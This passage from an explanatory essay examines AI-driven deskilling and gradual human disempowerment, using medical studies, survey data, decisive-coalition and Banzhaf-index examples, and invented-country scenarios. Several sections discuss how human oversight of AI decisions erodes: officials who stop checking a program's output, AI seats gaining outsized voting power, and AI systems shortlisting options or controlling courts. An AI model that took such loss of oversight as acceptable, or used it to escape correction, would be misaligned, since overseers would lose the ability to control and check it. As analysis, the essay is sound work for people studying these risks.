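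Even if AI did cause the fall, the study measured only how the doctors performed on days without the software while they still used it on other days. A country that wanted to reverse such a change would need to know whether doctors regained their skill after the software was removed entirely.

The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's effects on doctors' skill can be undone. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

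| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the software. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they are not the work of rival teams.

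The trial is reassuring but inconclusive. The software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

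### Other experiments that take the AI away

Experiments outside medicine have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, which makes cause and effect clearer, but most have lasted only minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults problems with fractions. Some could ask GPT-5 for help until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

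Adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but the AI group had less practice during the session and may have been less willing to try once the help was gone. People who said they mainly asked for answers did worst (65%), while those who asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI (76%). People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

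Other short experiments have had mixed results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm in a workplace-style problem, and participants with less education did slightly better afterwards if they had used AI. None of these experiments shows whether people could take a task back after fifteen years.

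If AI did a task for long enough, many people would never have learned to do it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers who were learning an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Scientific American reports that 52 took part, and that those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. The researchers worked at Anthropic, so the result went against their employer's interest. People who have lost a skill may regain it with practice, but those who never learned it need teachers, and a country may run out of people who can teach it.

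### When the way back is not worth keeping

Some losses of skill do no harm. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of the stethoscope. Without it, many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart as doctors did in the eighteenth century, and nobody minds. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He later came to think that the technology had improved enough for surgeons to handle many such complications without opening the abdomen.

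Omer Ahmad, who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies in Rosenbluth's article that AI needs long-term human supervision. Developers train it on data from one period, and it may do worse as the world changes. If so, doctors need enough skill to notice its mistakes even if they never intend to work without it. The same reasoning applies to someone who takes marriage advice from an AI assistant, but hardly to someone who uses a calculator.

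Keeping the old way open can also do harm. Suppose a hospital made its inexperienced doctors do one colonoscopy in five without AI to keep in practice. Based on the Norwegian figures, they would find polyps in 31.9% of these patients instead of the 39.5% they would find with AI, so about 15 of every 1,000 patients overall would leave with a polyp that a doctor with AI would have found. The hospital might still think the practice justifies the harm to those patients.

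Some good changes should be hard to reverse. People who abolish slavery do not want to preserve slave markets in case abolition turns out to be a mistake, and constitutions protect basic rights partly so that a later majority cannot easily remove them. So if a country could not reverse a change, that is not evidence that it has declined.

Failing to make a change can also do permanent harm. If the advice centres have long queues, some people will sign ruinous contracts during the trial year, and a good trial result will not help them. The opportunity to make the change may also disappear. In the earlier example, if the government had only a one in four chance of still being able to make the change after the trial, waiting would be worth 0.25 × 36 − 5 = +4, the same as acting at once.

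### Value lock-in

In the most extreme case, one set of values governs a society and nobody is left with the means or the wish to replace it. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this value lock-in and warns against it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Conquerors and religious founders have often tried to make their values permanent, but rulers die, successors change their minds and rivals survive. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these obstacles, because its makers could build goals into systems that do not age and can be copied exactly. He thinks our values, like those of earlier generations, probably contain serious mistakes, which lock-in would preserve.

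Duvenaud's doubts about moral progress weaken this evidence from history, but MacAskill's conclusion requires only a modest chance of a serious mistake that lasts for thousands of years. The −80 matters in the example for the same reason.

MacAskill would like humanity to have a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people work out what a good society would be before they commit to one. Hanson objects that stopping everyone from taking irreversible steps would require a very powerful world government, which might never let the reflection end. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, since he accepts that people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse kind of lock-in. Hanson's objection is strong against a worldwide ban on irreversible steps, but much weaker against a country that merely prefers reversible steps when this requires little sacrifice.

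### Could the invented country give up its assistants?

Suppose in year fifteen researchers ask 2,000 regular users to live without an assistant for six months, to see how much of the ten-point fall in practical reason the users can reverse. The researchers also check what else the country would need to go back.

| Check | Finding in year fifteen (invented) |
|---|---|
| Skills | Users over 40 regain 7 of the 10 points, and users under 25 regain 2 |
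| Institutions | 90 of the 400 public advice centres are still open |
| Legal powers | Parliament can restrict the assistants and reopen the centres |
| An affordable switch | Training enough advisers would take six years |
| The wish to go back | 15% of users want to, rising to 40% among those who have tried it |

The older users were mostly out of practice, while many of the younger ones had never developed the skills. Even if Parliament ordered a return tomorrow, people would wait years for the advisers. The trial also makes going back look easier than it would be for the whole country, because the remaining centres can take a few thousand volunteers but could not cope if every user gave up the assistants at once.

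The rise from 15% to 40% suggests that habit explains some of the users' reluctance. The other 60% tried the alternative and still preferred the assistants, so a critic would need further evidence before calling them trapped.

A grandmother who dislikes the assistants and a grandson who likes them could both support keeping the 90 centres open. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistants will turn out badly, and that the centres would then prevent a loss of 80. The centres are worth 8 to him, so he should be willing to pay 5 to keep them open. If he puts the chance at 5%, they are worth only 4, and he could reasonably let them close.

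## Measuring human influence

A parliament's legal power to reopen advice centres matters little if voters and ministers no longer determine what the government does. That possibility is the core of gradual disempowerment. Researchers could test for it by asking who or what determines an outcome, which doesn't require a view on what a good society is.

The test still involves one value judgement, because someone has to choose which outcomes to count. In a year, software might settle 95 of a town council's 100 decisions, all about the timing of traffic lights, while the councillors settle the five that set the budget. Counting all 100 would make the councillors seem to have little influence, even though they control the budget. The grandmother and grandson in the invented country could probably agree on which decisions matter, even if they would vote differently on every one.

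### What Kulveit and colleagues would track

Kulveit and colleagues suggest different metrics for the economy, culture and the state.

| System | What to track |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income; AI's share of output, separate from both labour and capital; how many management decisions AI makes in large companies; how much AI systems spend without supervision; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
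| Culture | How much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are; changes in how people pass culture on |
| State | How complex laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services; how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

Only the last entry directly addresses whether what people want affects what they get. Most of the others track how much AI does, which is easier to count.

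Labour's share of income is the part paid to people for work, while the rest goes to owners as profit, rent or interest. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States, using a source they consulted in 2024. A large fall would suggest that the economy needs people less, and their argument depends on that need. But the share can also fall because companies face less competition or rents go up. It also doesn't measure who makes decisions, since it counts both a chief executive's salary and the wage of a driver who takes every instruction from an app.

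Wiblin objected to David Duvenaud that if people own all the AI systems, the profits still go to people, who will be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that they would own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without producing anything in it or deciding how it runs. Nobody can be sure, he said, that their property rights would survive this. He admitted that he had no decisive argument, and he thinks people could plausibly go on collecting a small rent forever.

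The share of published text that AI wrote has different weaknesses as a measure. Kulveit and colleagues rightly specify widely consumed content, since a website can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads. Detection is also unreliable. Suppose AI writes 20% of a country's articles, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the articles people wrote. It will flag 22% of all articles. If newer models write more like people and the detector catches only half of their articles, it will flag 14%. Researchers would report a fall even though AI's share was still 20%. Even a perfect detector could not show whether a politician dictated her argument to an AI or asked it what to think.

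Counting who leads the work would come closer to measuring who makes the decisions. Suppose an AI company reports that its own model led 25% of its research projects this year, up from 1% last year (both figures are invented). Such a rapid change would be relevant to the argument about implicit alignment, because researchers who object to a project can do less to stop it when the company needs them less. But the figure would depend on what the company means by "led", and outsiders would have reason to doubt it if the company had asked the same model to rate the projects. An AI system can lead a project that people chose and could cancel, so the figure would not mean that people had lost a quarter of their influence over the company's research. It would also describe only one AI developer, which is likely to use AI far more than a bakery or a court.

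### Attempts to build an index

Deger Turan, head of the forecasting site Metaculus and one of Kulveit's co-authors, has worked with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that they were "trying to make" it. They do not appear to have published it since.

Duvenaud explained that it is hard to measure whether people can still advance their interests because researchers have to define what it means for a group to want something. Suppose 60% of voters want lower taxes, 60% want better hospitals and 60% want less public debt. A government that fails to deliver one of the three may be ignoring voters, or it may be doing as well as any government could with conflicting demands.

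He also doubts that fixed quantities such as the employment rate are the right things to forecast. With Alec Radford, who helped create GPT, and others, he is training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. The team can then test how well a forecasting method predicts the headlines of 1940, and later use the same method to ask more open-ended questions about 2035 than an index allows. It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the old text, and a method that worked for the 1930s may fail if the world is now changing faster.

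A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of how much influence AI has over the economy, culture and society. This differs slightly from human influence, because people can lose influence without any machine gaining it. Duvenaud expects voters to keep electing politicians who promise to protect human jobs, and those politicians to give way each time because other countries are automating. The voters would then have less influence over policy even if every minister, adviser and civil servant were human, and an index that recorded only what AI systems do would not show that loss.

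### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux avoid some of these problems by studying groups that decide by known rules, such as committees, boards and parliaments. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

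Three proposed metrics of human influence are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition needs, and who those members are. These metrics apply to any group with a decision rule, so researchers could use them to compare a hospital board with a military command. They could also see whether people were losing influence at an increasing rate.

Suppose a committee of five in the invented country decides by majority vote which project receives a public grant. Any three members can decide the outcome, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. At first all ten are entirely human. If the government gives two of the seats to AI systems, only one all-human coalition is left, and it requires all three people to agree. Of the other nine, six combine two people with one AI system, and three combine one person with both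 AI systems.

Counting coalitions in this way treats the AI systems as independent, but copies of the same model may always vote together. The Banzhaf index shows how much this matters. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions that would lose their majority if that member left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Two AI systems that always agree act like one member with two votes. They are needed in six winning coalitions, three with one person and three with two. Each person is needed in only two, one with the AI pair and one with the two other people. The pair's share of the voting power is therefore

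6 / (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 50%

although it has only 40% of the seats.

| Seats held by AI | Share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions (of 10) | AI's Banzhaf share if it always votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 100% |

The third seat adds as much voting power as the first two combined. After that, the two remaining people's votes can't affect the result.

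The last row also illustrates the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They want organisations to monitor their distance from that state. However, a jury of twelve that has to be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, the whole jury, and a company whose founder owns most of the voting shares has just one, the founder. Researchers therefore have to look at who belongs to the coalition, as well as how many minimal coalitions there are, to tell a jury from a dictatorship or human rule from machine rule.

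The Banzhaf index also has a limit: it treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it measures the power that the rules give members, not how members vote. If developers trained both AI systems to vote the way most citizens would, the systems would still have 50% of the voting power, but the grants might follow public opinion more closely than before.

### Three ways for people to lose their say

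Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. One, which they call disenfranchisement, is that people lose their places in a decision. If the government automated part of the committee's work and cut its membership from five people to three, the smallest group that could decide a grant would shrink from three people to two, even though every coalition would still be entirely human.

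AI systems may also gain votes, as in the table. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, and they suggest policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as democratic government, military action and critical infrastructure. Suppose a grant needed three votes in favour, including at least two from people. If the two AI seats voted together, the human minimum would reduce their combined share of the voting power from 50% to 25%, which is less than their share of the seats, while keeping both AI systems on the committee.

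Such a rule doesn't address agenda control, in which AI selects the options that people see. Suppose all five seats belong to people again, but 100 projects apply for the grant and an AI system shortlists five, leaving out the one that all five members would have chosen. They unanimously pick another project and are satisfied with it. AI has changed the outcome, but there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, all human, and each person still has 20% of the voting power.

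Researchers would get a different answer if they treated the shortlisting as part of the decision. No project can win without a place on the list, so the AI system would belong to every minimal coalition. The result therefore depends on where researchers think the decision begins. Human secretaries have long shortlisted applications for committees, and anyone who counts the AI system has to count the secretary as well.

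A committee can also check how much the shortlist affects its decisions. In a random sample of, say, 40 rounds, it could read all 100 applications after voting on the shortlist. If it would still have chosen one of the five shortlisted projects in 38 of those rounds, the system mostly saved it reading time. If it preferred an excluded project in 25 of them, people had far less influence than one would expect from the voting rules.

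### Formal and real influence

People could keep their titles and votes while AI systems made the decisions. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide what it collects, whereas medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and how to spend them. Duvenaud expects politicians to become conduits for their AI advisers, and points out that this may work well in the short run, since good politicians already depend on human advisers.

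Boudreaux told RAND that signs to watch include how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. He and Moon are developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how a new model would affect human decision-making.

It is easy to record how often people override a program's decisions, but this override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose officials in the invented country check a program's decisions on benefit claims and override only the mistakes they find.

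| | Program's error rate | Errors that officials catch | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year zero | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Year fifteen, if the program has improved | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Year fifteen, if officials have stopped checking | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The override rate falls to 2% in both versions of year fifteen, but officials still have real influence in only one of them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests telling the two apart by sending officials decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. Officials would catch about 80% of these planted errors in the version where they have real influence and 20% in the other.

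A commenter on the proposal noted that oversight can fail for reasons this test doesn't cover. An official may spot a mistake but approve the decision anyway because rejecting it would make her liable for the result, or she may report it to an office that takes a year to respond. The test measures whether she notices errors, so researchers would also have to track whether anyone acts on her objections.

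### Delegation that serves people's aims

The same post warns that most proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, she may have lost control of her work, or she may be building something she could never have built before. The post recommends interviewing people about how they use AI as well as counting how often they use it. It also suggests asking how well they can predict what a system will do, because someone with a remote control for the universe but no labels on the buttons could change anything but not get what she wanted.

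Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper reserves the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and any realistic way to restore it. On their account, this could happen while people remained alive and prosperous.

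That distinction is sensible, but it makes measurement harder. A record of who chose each project can't distinguish a grant committee that lets AI choose but could take the decision back tomorrow from one that has forgotten how to choose. Researchers would need both the record and a test of whether people could go back to deciding for themselves.

### Influence held by a few people

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the influence of people in general. If one man owned every AI system and they all did exactly what he wanted, human influence as a whole could look undiminished, although everyone else had lost theirs. The same problem arises if the developer of the two AI systems on the grant committee tells them how to vote. The developer has then gained half the voting power, and it would be misleading to say that machines have it.

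A proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute would address this with an AI Power Disparity Index, which compares the power that different groups have to shape AI. It argues that a democracy's legitimacy depends on institutions that spread power out, and that an overall measure could track the disparities AI creates, as existing indices track countries' levels of democracy. The index would complement a measure of human influence, since people could be losing power to machines, to a few other people, or to both. The remedies also differ, because taking AI systems off a committee helps little if their developer then chooses the human members.

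### Who decides for the users of AI assistants?

In the invented country, most serious personal decisions have no committee or voting rule, but researchers can still estimate how much difference each party makes. Suppose they recruit adults who have a job offer in another city and ask which way each is leaning. They send some to an AI assistant and others to a counsellor at a public advice centre. Within each group, they randomly assign each person an adviser that tends to favour either taking the job or staying near family. The figures show how many people take the job.

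| Adviser | Person was leaning towards | Adviser favours the job | Adviser favours staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Taking the job | 80% | 50% |
| AI assistant | Staying | 50% | 20% |
| Counsellor | Taking the job | 85% | 70% |
| Counsellor | Staying | 35% | 20% |

Among people who used the assistant, their own leaning made a difference of 30 percentage points, and so did the assistant's. Among those who saw a counsellor, their own leaning made a difference of 50 points and the counsellor's made a difference of 15. People therefore had more influence over their own decisions with a counsellor. The grandmother and grandson could accept this result and still disagree about whether it was bad, since the assistant may have given better reasons.

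The effect on the whole country depends on how many people use the same assistant. If 60% of adults use one company's assistant and it switches from favouring staying to favouring the job, 18 in every 100 adults with such an offer will decide differently (60% of 30 points). When only 5% used it, the switch would have affected 1.5 in 100. Counsellors could hardly have such an effect, because they lean in different directions and their influences partly cancel out.

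The 18 in 100 would be the same whether the company's managers chose the switch or training produced it by accident, without anyone choosing it. In the first case, a few people have gained influence over everyone else. To tell which happened, researchers would need to see the company's records as well as its users' decisions.

### Could losing influence be good?

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis accept that people may lose relative power to AI but doubt that this must be bad. They point to the European aristocracy, which lost relative power as industry created new wealth. Aristocrats did not have to become poorer for others to become richer, and the many non-aristocrats gained a great deal. The critics think people could likewise live well beside AI systems that grow more powerful and pursue different goals. If those systems have experiences or interests of their own, their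 gains may also count morally.

The critics argue that people would still have property to offer once machines do every job better. Retired people already live on savings, investments and pensions without selling their labour, and whole populations might do the same. The law would protect them, just as it now protects each of us from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any one person.

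Both parts of this answer are weaker than they look. Suppose people and AI systems each control half of a country's capital, and people's capital grows by 3% a year while the AI systems' grows by 6%. After fifty years, people are more than four times as rich but own only 19% of the total. They could narrow the gap by having AI invest for them, if those systems really work for them. The law protects a weak person today because other people make it, enforce it and may need its protection themselves. We cannot assume that AI systems in charge of courts and police would have the same reasons to uphold it.

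Duvenaud also reads the history differently, saying that English aristocrats started with land and political connections and could see what was happening, but still got little of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. If he is right, the example is less comforting for anyone in the aristocrats' position. It doesn't refute the critics, though, since everyone else could have gained far more than the aristocrats lost.

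A stronger reply is that influence protects whatever else people value. Boudreaux calls agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". When Wiblin asked Duvenaud whose good he had in mind, Duvenaud said that people don't have to settle this first, because if they keep control, they can still choose a future full of digital minds if they later conclude it would be better. If they lose control and nobody endorses the result, they can't choose a different future.

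This gives people with very different values a shared reason to keep their influence. A priest, an atheist and an artist all need some say over the future if they want it to contain what they care about. But influence protects bad aims as well as good ones. Aristocrats used theirs to protect their privileges, which is one reason hardly anyone wants to restore it. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter, people might likewise use their control to ignore those interests. The reply is therefore strong for anyone mainly concerned with what happens to people, but it will not persuade someone who gives human and artificial minds equal weight.

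### The premise that turns less influence into decline

The argument from measurement to decline needs a step that the measurements cannot supply:

1. What people want and do makes less difference than it used to.
2. Other things being equal, a society is worse when what its people want and do makes less difference.
3. So, other things being equal, the society has become worse.

The metrics and coalition counts can support only the argument's first claim. Someone who calls the change a decline also has to defend the middle premise and show that improvements elsewhere don't make up for the loss.

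People can accept that premise for different reasons. Some think it matters in itself that people run their own affairs, even if they run them badly. In their view, people living comfortably under a wise machine have already lost something. Others value influence only because people who lack it are likely to lose other things later. This second reason is partly a prediction, so evidence could count against it, but that evidence may take a long time to arrive. Duvenaud expects the average person to do very well at first. He thinks the danger comes later, when land or energy grows scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

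Suppose people live at a level of 100 while they keep their influence and at 150 after giving it up. Once they have given it up, there is a 10% chance in each decade that they fall permanently to 10. Their expected level after *n* decades is then

10 + 140 × 0.9ⁿ

The average is 136 after one decade and 102 after four, but only 93 after five. The exchange looks good on average for about forty years and bad after that, although people who had been lucky would still be living at 150 at that point. If the risk were 1% per decade, the average would stay above 100 for more than four centuries. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement of influence, and agree that influence matters only for what it protects, but still disagree about whether the society was worse off because one put the risk at 10% per decade and the other at 1%.

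## Checking whether the change went unnoticed

Even if a country has changed for the worse, its people may have known about it all along. Researchers can check what people knew without first deciding whether the change was bad. In the invented country, the share of adults who discuss serious decisions with another person fell from 80% to 50% in fifteen years, and hardly anyone there complains about it.

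### Four ways of not noticing

People who say nothing about the fall in how much people talk could be in any of four positions. Some don't know that anything has changed. Some know that people talk less but think the fall was small. Others know the figures and don't mind. And some mind but can't do anything about it by themselves, so they look much like people who never noticed.

In Pauly's example of the three careers, none of the scientists knew that 85% of the stock had gone. They would presumably have been alarmed if they had.

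Someone who knows the figures and doesn't mind may be content with the change, or her preferences may have adapted to what is available. The same doubt applies to the users who approved of risky conversations with Claude. A critic who counts her as evidence that nobody noticed is assuming that the change was a decline.

People who mind the change but can't act have a coordination problem, like the owner of the hammer factory. For example, a man may want to talk over a job offer with his friends, but they have all got out of the habit. Telling him the national figures wouldn't help, but an agreement among his friends to meet every Thursday might.

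### Comparing memories with a record

Environmental researchers have long studied this kind of forgetting. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages see the state of nature. Of the 77 measures in those studies, 64 pointed clearly one way or the other. In 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or saw more change.

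This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result regardless of its size or statistical significance, and about 80% of the measures came from groups such as fishers and farmers. They also didn't require studies to have an independent record of the environment, and without one we can't tell whether the young have forgotten or the old are idealising their youth. A 60-year-old may also report more change than a 25-year-old because she has lived through more of it, in which case both reports are accurate.

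Some researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports that experience made no significant difference to how abundant people thought various species were or ought to be. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but it would probably have been too small to matter much in practice.

A better check has four steps:

1. Find a record that somebody made before the change.
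2. Ask people what the level was at that date and what it is now.
3. Compare their answers with the record.
4. Ask separately whether they mind, both before and after they see the record.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* describes online questionnaires about long-term changes in ten British bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants were more likely to know about the declines in house sparrows and tree pipits and to support protecting them. A few participants knew well how common the birds were now but remembered no change. The link between knowledge and support suggests that some people would object to a decline if they knew about it. But older people may care more about birds for other reasons, so showing people the record and seeing who changes their mind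 would be more informative.

Suppose researchers in the invented country do this in year fifteen, asking 1,000 adults about the share of people who talk serious decisions over with someone.

| Fall that people believed had happened | Adults | Called it a loss before seeing the record | Called it a loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or less than 5 points | 350 | 0 | 130 |
| 5 to 19 points | 300 | 120 | 160 |
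| 20 points or more | 350 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 490 |

The real fall was 30 points, so 650 people either missed it or greatly underestimated it. Of the 350 who knew roughly how large it was, 150 didn't mind. The other 200 did, but 160 of them said they could do nothing about it alone.

The relevant figure for whether the change went unnoticed is the 65% of adults who had the facts wrong. Adding all four positions together gives 96% who failed to notice the loss or respond to it, but that total includes people who had the facts right. A smaller group, 17%, called the change a loss only after seeing the record. They are most like Pauly's scientists, who lacked only the information. Another 51% still saw no loss when they knew the figures.

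Two precautions would make these numbers more trustworthy. First, people guess percentages badly, so researchers should also ask about a habit that hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of adults ate with relatives every week at both dates, but people guess that the old figure was 65%. A guess of 65% for talking decisions over then doesn't show that they have forgotten anything. Second, researchers should test whether the wording of the record affects the answers. They could tell half the sample that the share who talk to someone fell from 80% to 50%, and the other half that the share who decide without talking to anyone rose from 20% to 50%. If far more people in the first group call the change a loss, some of the objection comes from the wording.

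### What people say about AI

Judging by the public surveys, nobody has yet published a check of this kind for AI's effects on a whole society, but pollsters have often asked about awareness of AI and worry about it. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has the longest series. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in late 2022. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

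Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 what AI would do to people's abilities. Gottfried and colleagues later asked 2,605 chatbot users how chatbots were affecting their own abilities.

| | All adults: AI will make people worse at it | All adults: AI will make people better at it | Users: chatbots hurt their own | Users: chatbots help their own |
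|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53% | 16% | 22% | 43% |
| Relationships | 50% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | Not asked | Not asked |

In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 57% of adults said they had little or no say in whether AI was used in their lives. The share who wanted more control over how it was used had risen from 55% to 61% in a year. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) also reports that majorities of Americans view AI's effects on creativity and relationships negatively.

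Americans may be unusually worried about AI. *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of Pew's work republished by NASCUS, an association of US credit-union regulators, reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. That fits UNDP's survey, in which only people in the most developed countries expected a marked loss of control.

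Half of adults expected AI to damage people's relationships, but 72% of chatbot users said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their own. (Among all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots, 7% say chatbots hurt their relationships, according to the Pew Research Center.) This gap doesn't show that users are overlooking their own losses, because one question was about the future of society and the other about the respondent's life now, and the two surveys covered different people. Users could be right that nothing has happened to them yet. The harm may also fall on other people, such as an aunt whose nieces no longer call her, and they may not use chatbots themselves.

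Young adults' growing concern about AI is also hard to explain by Pauly's mechanism. If each generation takes the world it finds as normal, the young should be the least worried. They were in 2021, when 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. By 2026 the figure was 55%, higher than for people aged 50 to 64. However, today's young adults grew up before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and can remember school without it. Polls of adults will start to include people without that memory only in 2035, when children who were five in 2022 turn 18.

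### Missing the cumulative effect

Americans have clearly noticed AI, and most of them worry about it. Many worry about the very things that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Among those in Kennedy and colleagues' survey who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason, given by 27% in their own words, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

Defenders of the claim can reply that people notice the technology but miss its cumulative effect. Boudreaux told RAND that each decision to hand something over to AI may make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

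In the invented country, even people who pay attention could miss the decline. The share who talk decisions over fell by an average of two points a year. If pollsters interviewed 1,000 new people each year, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points between one survey and the next. They could therefore truthfully report "no significant change" fifteen times in a row. Someone would have to compare year fifteen with year zero to see the full 30-point fall.

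The reply is plausible, and worry about AI doesn't refute it, because a person can worry a lot about AI without knowing whether her neighbours talk to each other less than they used to. But the Pew surveys don't support the reply either, because Pew asked people how they feel and what they expect, not what the level of anything used to be. To test the reply, researchers would have to ask about the whole period and compare the answers with a record. If most people in the invented country put the old share at about 80%, they have noticed the cumulative effect, and defenders of the reply should stop calling the change "unnoticed".

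### Why complaints about morals don't help

Surveys on whether morals are getting worse provide little evidence either way, because people tend to say yes whatever is happening. Suppose 75% of adults say yes in countries where morals are getting worse, and 70% say yes in countries where they aren't. Someone who thought decline as likely as not, and then heard a randomly chosen adult say yes, should raise her estimate of the chance of decline from 50% to about 52%.

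Such complaints are also poor evidence that people have noticed a particular change. A grandfather who says that morals have declined may be thinking of bad language on television and not know that fewer people now ask their relatives for advice. Every generation complains, but that is not a reason to dismiss a warning, because people would complain during a real decline too.

A rise in complaints is more informative than a steady level. The increase in concern about AI from 37% to 52% needs an explanation, though people reading more news about AI may account for part of it. Specific complaints are even more informative, because researchers can compare "my friends never ask me anything now" with what the friends did ten years earlier, if records exist.

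### Which records to keep now

People tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* discusses this habit while comparing centuries of written accounts of extreme weather with natural traces of the same events. The comparison suggests that writers judged the severity of a drought or flood partly by comparing it with earlier ones. We can expect plenty of records of AI's scandals and breakthroughs, but nobody is likely to record whom people ordinarily ask for advice unless researchers set out to do so.

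The most useful records would therefore describe ordinary behaviour: whom people consulted about their last serious decision, how long they took over it, and whether anyone tried to change their mind. Researchers should also ask what people consider normal, for example how many friends they would expect to ring them before they divorced. In fifteen years, those answers would show whether expectations had changed along with behaviour. CBS News reports a proposal to track how much work people hand over to AI and which jobs AI can do, in enough detail to show what is happening in, for example, call centres.

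To measure change over time, surveys have to keep their questions the same. Until 2026, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% of adults said yes in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues instead asked whether people ever use one, and 49% said yes. The new wording leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real increase may be larger than 16 points, but we can't tell by how much. When pollsters need to change a question, they can ask half the sample the old version and half the new one for a year, which shows how much of any difference comes from the wording.

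Interviewing the same people again would help, since a new sample can't show who has forgotten their own earlier answers. It also matters who keeps the records. AI companies know the most about how people use their products, but they can stop collecting a figure that embarrasses them. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers warns that time can warp individual and collective memories, and says nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

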